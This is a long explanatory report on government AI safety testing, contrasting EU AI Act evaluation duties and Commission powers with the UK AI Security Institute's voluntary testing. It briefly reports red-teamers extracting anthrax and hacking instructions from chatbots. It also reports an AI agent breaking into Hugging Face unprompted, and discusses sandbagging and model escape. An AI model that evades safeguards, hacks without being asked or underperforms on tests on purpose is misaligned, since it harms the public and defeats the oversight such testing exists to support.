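# Government AI safety testing in the European Union and the United Kingdom: what each requires and how they differ

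## What is government AI safety testing, and who does it in the EU and the UK?

In government AI safety testing, public bodies examine the most capable AI models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. European Union law requires developers to test their own models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it and fine its developer. In the United Kingdom, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models itself, often before release, but only with the developer's agreement. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or act on a result.

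The models in question are general-purpose AI models. A model, the trained core of an AI product, is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training on text, images and code until the program gives useful answers. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, translating a letter or finding a fault in a program, and that many companies can build it into their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, "general-purpose AI model" is a legal category, and the company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its "provider". The common term "frontier model", for one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has no legal meaning in the Act.

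A model's abilities come from training and aren't written in by hand, so the developer learns what they are by trying the model out. For example, to learn whether a model can break into a company's network, an engineer has to give it a network and watch what it does, because the code won't show her the answer.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Depending on its design, it measures what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. These results can differ widely for the same model.

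Ability tests set the model a task and record how far it gets. AISI spent five months building one called Zero Energy, in which the model must attack a simulated computer network belonging to a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed the attack. According to *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help. The testers ran the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in an attack. This suits a test of ability, since a refusal would have revealed nothing about the model's skill, but it means the result does not describe what a member of the public could get the product to do.

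Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer puts between a model and a user who wants to misuse it. Testers measure them by attacking them, which is called red-teaming. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times profile of AISI, opens with four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after the experts used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of materials and instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The time an attack takes is a useful measure because a safeguard that takes experts several weeks to break protects the public better than one that takes an afternoon.

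Tendency concerns what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In July 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out a chain of actions on its own) running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. Joana Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, described it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. A test of hacking skill could have shown that such an agent was able to do this. Whether it would do so unprompted is a separate question, which the AI Security Institute lists in its research programme under "alignment", meaning how reliably AI systems behave as intended.

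### Why governments wanted tests of their own

Developers run all these tests too and publish reports on the results, but they also want to sell the models they test. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament of 12 October, the current AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), argued that the government must keep the expertise to understand the risks independently. Even an honest developer may stop testing too early if it is racing its competitors.

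AISI's record partly supports the argument. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star. The developers' own checks had therefore left gaps, but this does not show that their reports misstated anything. AISI tells the companies about the gaps it finds so that they can fix them.

Governments also have to make their own decisions, and a developer's report is a poor basis for them. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's public authority on computer security, told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It advised them to disconnect every system that doesn't need the internet, as Turkey's public broadcaster reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The prime minister, Andy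 Burnham, received the findings before AISI published them.

Burnham had also received a letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), titled *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. On 30 November he quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee: AISI believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Because this warning came from the state's own scientists, it carries a different weight from one made by a company with a product to sell. According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham used the letter to argue for an international agreement in 2027, when Britain will preside over the G20.

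The public gains less from the arrangement than ministers do, because AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders now often have to trust the government's claims instead of the company's.

### From Bletchley Park to August 2026

The British institute grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". That summer, a government taskforce began recruiting researchers. In November 2023, at a summit of governments and companies at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. According to its own posts, the institute had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, and in April it agreed to test models jointly with its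 new American counterpart. Late that year the two institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In February 2025 the government, by then Labour, changed the name to AI Security Institute, marking a shift in emphasis towards national security threats and crime, and away from issues such as bias and freedom of speech. In mid-2026 the institute still listed AI's influence on people's views and society's resilience as AI spreads among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse and the control of AI systems.

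The EU's approach to AI safety testing began with product safety law. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI products according to their use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the final text has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with the duties of providers of general-purpose models starting in August 2025. All these providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also deal with systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from those models' capabilities.

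For a year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Soares explained that it has been able to investigate providers, order them to correct a breach and fine them only since 2 August 2026. The EU's enforcement powers were therefore four months old in early December 2026, whereas AISI had been testing models for nearly three years.

### Testing models and checking products

Testing a general-purpose model is different from checking an AI product for a particular use, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other. For example, a software firm might build a general-purpose model into a tool for sorting job applications. Testers of the model would examine what it could do in anybody's hands, including a criminal's. A check on the product would cover whether the tool treats applicants fairly and lets a human overrule it.

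The AI Act uses the term "high-risk AI systems" for products in sensitive fields such as hiring, policing and medicine. Before selling one, its maker must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For some products, an outside body must do the assessment. The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can try out a product under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market.

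These duties do not yet apply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay did not affect the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models.

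The UK has no equivalent statute. It leaves AI products to the regulator of each field. For example, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office is responsible where recruiters or police forces use personal data.

### The EU's bodies

The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. It can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security reported. It is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency, so its powers legally belong to the Commission. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team.

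Two other bodies advise the AI Office. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps ensure that the Act is applied consistently across the EU. It does not test models or punish companies. The scientific panel is a group of independent experts selected by the Commission. It advises the AI Office on evaluation methods and can send it a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", when it suspects that a particular model poses an EU-wide risk.

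National authorities in the member states supervise most other AI systems on their territory, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does the same for the EU's own institutions. If a national authority investigating a product needs information about the underlying model and the provider will not give it, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

### The UK's bodies

In the UK, AISI does the testing. It is a research organisation, not a regulator, and has more than 100 technical staff. Major developers let it examine their models before release under voluntary agreements, according to the Reuters report *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. AISI cannot penalise a developer that declines.

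Until July 2026, AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Burnham became prime minister that month and abolished the department within days. A fact sheet of 22 July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* more specifically placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, AISI's website still placed it within DSIT, but the website is probably out of date, since the Cabinet Office has been acting as the parent department. In September, for example, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a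 change in AISI's leadership.

The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but further from some of its natural partners. Cyber security policy went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and The Record pointed out that this separated it from AI security work for the first time. The business department took on emerging technologies. James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, questioned how much of this the minister nominally in charge of AI would oversee from day to day.

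The NCSC sits outside these ministries, as part of the intelligence and security agency GCHQ. It uses its knowledge of threats to advise and defend, as it did after the Zero Energy test, but it does not approve or forbid AI models. In October Narayan announced that the NCSC, AISI and the digital department would together develop ways to contain incidents with AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. This joint work may reduce the separation between them somewhat. The government also promised to consider stronger protections in a cyber security bill already before Parliament. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found in these plans "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

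## Which models does EU law cover, and what must their developers test?

The AI Act's testing duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model falls into that class if it either matches the most advanced models in ability or has a comparable impact. Article 2 (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so OpenAI in San Francisco comes under the same rules as Mistral in Paris.

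The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds a working rule that a model counts if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two decimal numbers).

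### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no agreed way to measure this directly, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations in total, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus did not change this threshold, which still appears in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

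A developer can estimate where its model will fall before it starts training. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). It then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more per parameter.

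Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

With 400 billion parameters and the same data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, well above it.

The formula covers a single training run, but the Act counts cumulative compute. According to Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The developer of the smaller model above could therefore use only another 10^24 operations, about a ninth of the original run, before reaching the threshold. The formula also overstates the compute of "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply.

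A more basic problem is that compute doesn't measure a model's ability. Better data and algorithms let a developer get more out of the same number of operations, and a trained model can improve its answers by working on them for longer. According to the recital (on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya), thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Article 51 obliges the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress requires it, and in May 2026 the Commission described the threshold as "currently under review". To change it, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three.

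### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the period begins when the model meets the condition or when it "becomes known" that it will. Developers plan large training runs and reserve computing capacity in advance, so the duty to notify will often arise before training is complete.

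The provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough evidence. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model could submit test results showing that the model was far less capable than the leading ones.

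The Commission can also place a model in the class without a notification, either when it discovers one that a provider should have reported or when a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output, as Prighter's *Annex XIII* sets out. They also include benchmark results and reach, and a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Omnibus did not change this annex.

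A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but it must give new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Older models, internal use and modified models

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line with the Act (European Commission, 2025). Article 111(3) sets this transition period, and the Omnibus did not change it, though it amended other parts of Article 111. The extra time matters little for the most capable models because developers replace them quickly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out in September 2026, so it gets no transition period.

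The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider places a model on the market even if it only builds the model into its own product and makes that product available or puts it into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff therefore cannot assume it is exempt from the Act.

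Most companies that adapt somebody else's model do not take on its provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative limit for the compute used in adapting a model, at one third of the compute used to train the original. For instance, a firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails would not normally become a provider if it stays below that limit.

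### ESM3, a model the category may not reach

The company EvolutionaryScale developed ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. These models could help researchers develop vaccines, but they might also help somebody design a more dangerous pathogen.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's abilities with seven steps in a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They made these ratings themselves, without laboratory measurements, so the danger is plausible but unproven. They also cite researchers who think current biological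 tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk, since an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to avoid detection.

Even if it were proven, the Act might not apply to ESM3. Only general-purpose models can be classed as having systemic risk, and ESM3 fails the Commission's working rule for general-purpose models because it doesn't process human language. The Commission chose language as a criterion because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. Its guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to represent weather or physical systems, and ESM3 resembles these models.

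There is some support for Qureshi and colleagues' broader reading. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if their developers trained them in a certain way on large amounts of data, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a possible input or output, which suggests legislators had such models in mind. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

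The paper appears to overstate the training compute of the smallest ESM3 model. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the general-purpose criterion, but the model's 1.4 billion parameters and the reported 771 billion tokens imply about 6.5 × 10^21 under the usual approximation. The published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If the smaller estimate is right, the gap in the law is wider than the paper suggests, because the smallest model, which anyone can download, would fail the compute criterion as well as the language one. The larger versions are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

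The paper proposes four remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act, or it could revise its guidelines to include models that perform many tasks within one scientific field. Legislators could amend Article 51 so that a model need not be general-purpose to carry systemic risk, though this would take much longer. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The paper favours combining designation with new guidelines, which the Commission could do without new legislation. A company could still challenge in court whether a protein model is "general-purpose".

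### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 contains the additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the July 2026 text. Providers must:

- evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
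- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

Article 55 does not prescribe particular tests, set a pass mark or mention outside evaluators. The detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, for providers of systemic-risk models, is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

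### The Code's process, from framework to release

A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. The framework specifies when the company will run quick tests during development and what levels of risk it will accept. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), the signatory must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also review the framework every 12 months.

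The next task is to identify the risks. The Code names four that every signatory must examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model could make it easier to develop or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could help attackers, or carry out attacks itself.
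- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen. A cyber scenario might describe a criminal group using the model to find a flaw in hospital software, write an attack and spread it.

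The signatory must then find out how likely these scenarios are. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", which can range from question sets to red-teaming. Appendix 3 also requires that the results reflect the model's behaviour rather than a flaw in the test, be informative about conditions outside the test, and be reproducible by others.

Appendix 3 also requires serious elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training. A model that fails a hacking test after ten attempts with a basic prompt may well pass with better tools and a thousand attempts. Testers should try at least as hard as the people who might realistically misuse the model, and they must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They need enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, enough computing power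 for long runs and repeats, and suitable access to the model, which can include a version without its usual safeguards.

The company combines the evaluation results with other evidence, such as expert interviews and market analysis, to estimate how likely and severe each harm is. It then compares these estimates with the limits in its framework. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must not release the model as planned. It has to add safeguards or restrict access, then reassess the risks. It may have to withdraw a model that is already on the market.

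A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must describe the model, its risks, the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing it. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why there were none. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version on time. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

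### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Signatories must test the model themselves and also have independent external evaluators test it. There are two exceptions, which signatories apply to each systemic risk separately, so a model might need external testing for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation.

The first exception is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The company compares the new model with a reference model that has normally been through the Code's full process and whose risks it found acceptable. The exception applies only if the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and no known change in design, abilities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of last year's model could qualify, but a new flagship that is better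 at hacking should not. The company makes the initial judgement.

The other exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It can then proceed without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. So the Code allows a company to release a model without outside testing even when the model is more capable than any before it.

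### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, signatories collect user feedback, speak to affected groups and look for signs of misuse. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. This requirement has the same exception for similarly safe or safer models. Signatories generally have to update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months.

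Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets fixed deadlines for doing so. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from the company's control | 5 days |
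| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report can be brief, because the company may not yet know what happened. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

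The Commission's initial list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to testing. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. A year later, the Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "most of the relevant providers" were signatories, but did not name them.

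A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", unless it follows a European harmonised standard, a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code and explain the differences. They should also expect more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. A non-signatory like Meta can therefore choose different tests but must persuade the Commission that they are good enough, whereas a signatory can rely on the Code to show compliance.

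A provider that complies with a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, but signing and following the Code does not create this presumption.

### Should developers set their own limits?

The Code requires each signatory to set its own definition of acceptable risk. Two companies could therefore follow the Code's procedure and reach opposite decisions about very similar models. One might decide not to release a model that can attack a well-defended network on its own, while the other might accept this ability as long as its safeguards block most harmful requests.

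Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) criticise this kind of discretion in *Regulating AI Agents*, arguing that the Act's reliance on self-regulation, through codes and standards that industry helps to shape, could weaken the constraints on AI agents. The concern applies to other models too, because the commercial pressure that can cut testing short also gives a company a reason to set a limit its model can meet.

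Letting developers set their own risk limits has practical advantages. Nobody has established how much a model with a given score on a hacking test increases the probability of a major attack, so a limit set by the Commission would also depend heavily on judgement. It could become outdated quickly, as the review of the compute threshold suggests. Developers know their models better than anyone else, and the Code requires them to justify their limits and define them in measurable terms that the AI Office can check. A company that relaxed its limit just before a release would have to explain the change.

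This does more to stop companies from breaking their limits than from setting lenient ones. The Code has no common scale for comparing two companies' limits, so much depends on whether the AI Office challenges the justifications it receives. The office may also evaluate a model itself when the provider's information is insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

### How much testing is proportionate?

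EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately, so the Commission cannot demand every test that might be informative. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, February 2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues tried to work out what this means for AI. The article grew out of workshops that the AI Office organised. Several of its authors work there but wrote in a personal capacity.

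Under the principle, an evaluation must be suitable, which the paper takes to mean that it provides enough information about the risk. To do so, it should be realistic, closely tied to that risk and scientifically rigorous. It should also be sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, which a test can no longer do once every new model passes it.

An evaluation must also be necessary, meaning that no evaluation with a lighter burden would be equally effective. The burden includes money, computing time, staff and intrusion into the provider's business, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. The burden must also not clearly outweigh the value of the information. Under the paper's approach, this depends on how risky the model appears and how large the provider is. Difficulties that a provider created for itself would count for less, which could apply to a company that leaves a week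 for testing before a launch date it chose.

They recommend starting with tests that take few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The first test could be HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but a pass proves little, because real attackers don't get this hint. The next test could be BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to take the most resources.

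The method would spare developers of weaker models a lot of expensive testing, but it is less likely to reduce testing much for frontier models. A model that can complete AISI's Zero Energy attack will pass a simple screening test, so its developer would still have to run the demanding ones.

If evaluators start with low-effort tests, a model may fail only because the prompts were weak or it was sandbagging, and they could stop just before finding a dangerous ability. Mougan and colleagues partly address this by requiring the model to fail "convincingly and unambiguously". They also argue that the precautionary principle, another principle of EU law, weighs considerably in favour of continuing until evaluators have adequate confidence in their estimate. Requiring less of smaller providers is harder to reconcile with precaution, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large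 one's.

The paper acknowledges that it has no formula for weighing information against burden. Its cyber example compares the three tests in words, without measuring the burden of each or how much it reduces uncertainty. If a provider argued that CyberGym was excessive for its model, the Commission would have to judge that case individually. EU courts allow it some discretion in such complex technical assessments, provided that it has evidence to support them.

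## When can the European Commission test a model itself?

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when it lacks the information to judge whether the provider complies with the AI Act, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers two rounds of written questions but had not publicly reported evaluating any model under the Act.

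### Alerts and requests for information

The scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a qualified alert. Article 90 allows this if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. For example, if outside researchers showed that a newly released model could break into hospital networks without help, the panel could report this in an alert, and the Commission could use its investigative powers to look into it. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert and can investigate without one.

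The usual first step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. In the hospital case, the AI Office might ask for the results of the provider's own hacking tests and the prompts, tools and computing budget behind them. The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

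### The two grounds for an evaluation

A provider's documents may not reveal a danger that its own tests missed. Article 92(1), in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, therefore allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, for either of these purposes:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient;
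- to investigate EU-wide systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after a qualified alert.

The compliance ground applies to every general-purpose model, but the Commission must first try to get the information from the provider. If the provider supplies a complete and convincing file, the Commission can't use this ground. The risk ground applies only to the most advanced models, and the text doesn't require a suspected breach or an unsatisfactory answer. The Commission could therefore go straight to evaluating one of these models, although the principle of proportionality would still require it to show that a lighter step would not be enough.

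The AI Office can run the tests itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. A request for access must give the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal. Before requesting access, the office may hold another structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

### What access can the Commission demand?

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and through other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

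Article 2 of this regulation lists several forms of access. The examples in the table show how evaluators might use them.

| Form of access | Possible use in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model prompts and record its answers, as a business customer would |
| Internal access | Try versions or tools that only the company's staff can use |
| Source code | Check how the software around the model applies its safeguards |
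| Model weights (the model's parameters) | Run the model on other computers, or train it further to remove its refusals |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the machines and software that run the model |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state | Pause a task and change the information that the system is working with |

The list is not exhaustive, and access can extend to everything the provider's employees have, but it must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". An API would probably be enough to check whether customers can get a finished product to give them instructions for making anthrax. The Commission would have a better case for demanding the weights if it wanted to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

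The Commission must specify the access it wants in a formal decision, and the decision can set minimum speeds. An agent may need thousands of steps to finish a hacking task, and evaluators repeat each task many times, so a slow connection could ruin a test even if the provider grants access. The regulation also requires providers to remove any technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". These might include a daily cap on prompts, or a filter that blocks hacking requests if the evaluators want to measure the model's ability and not its safeguards.

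The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. A provider could use such logs to learn the test questions and train its next model on them, or to work out which weakness the Commission suspects. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, so they have good reason to keep logging on when they give outsiders access to their systems. The Commission can require providers to disable logging only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, and the two sides could well disagree about how much is necessary.

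### Restrictions, withdrawal and interim measures

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request under Article 93 that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction might limit access to vetted security firms. Withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also covers copies that customers already have, so it would be very hard to carry out for a model that anyone can download.

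The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The provider can offer to take such measures itself during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. If the provider breaks this commitment, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it had closed.

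Because an evaluation takes time, Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning a finding that appears justified on first examination. The order can prevent a model from being made available on the market.

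This power may be open to challenge. The European Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act, which authorise it to arrange evaluations and to set out the procedure for fines. A company facing an interim ban could argue that neither provision lets the Commission create a power to ban models. The Commission had not announced any interim measures by early December, so the argument is untested.

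### Fines and the right to be heard

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm blog, 2026). The ceiling is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but €15 million for a company with a turnover of €100 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

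Fines for prohibited practices, such as social scoring, can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The 7% maximum that some reports give does not apply to a provider that fails to test its model.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. If the provider asks to see the Commission's file, it receives the documents the findings mention, with other companies' trade secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file but must not share it with the provider. If the evidence included a competitor's confidential test results, for instance, the provider's own engineers couldn't examine them and would have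 to rely on the outside experts.

For other measures, Article 94 applies the EU's general rules on product supervision, which normally give a company at least ten working days to comment but let the authority act first in an emergency.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The absence of fines in the first months is therefore weak evidence of how these cases will end.

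### Can the Commission test a model before release?

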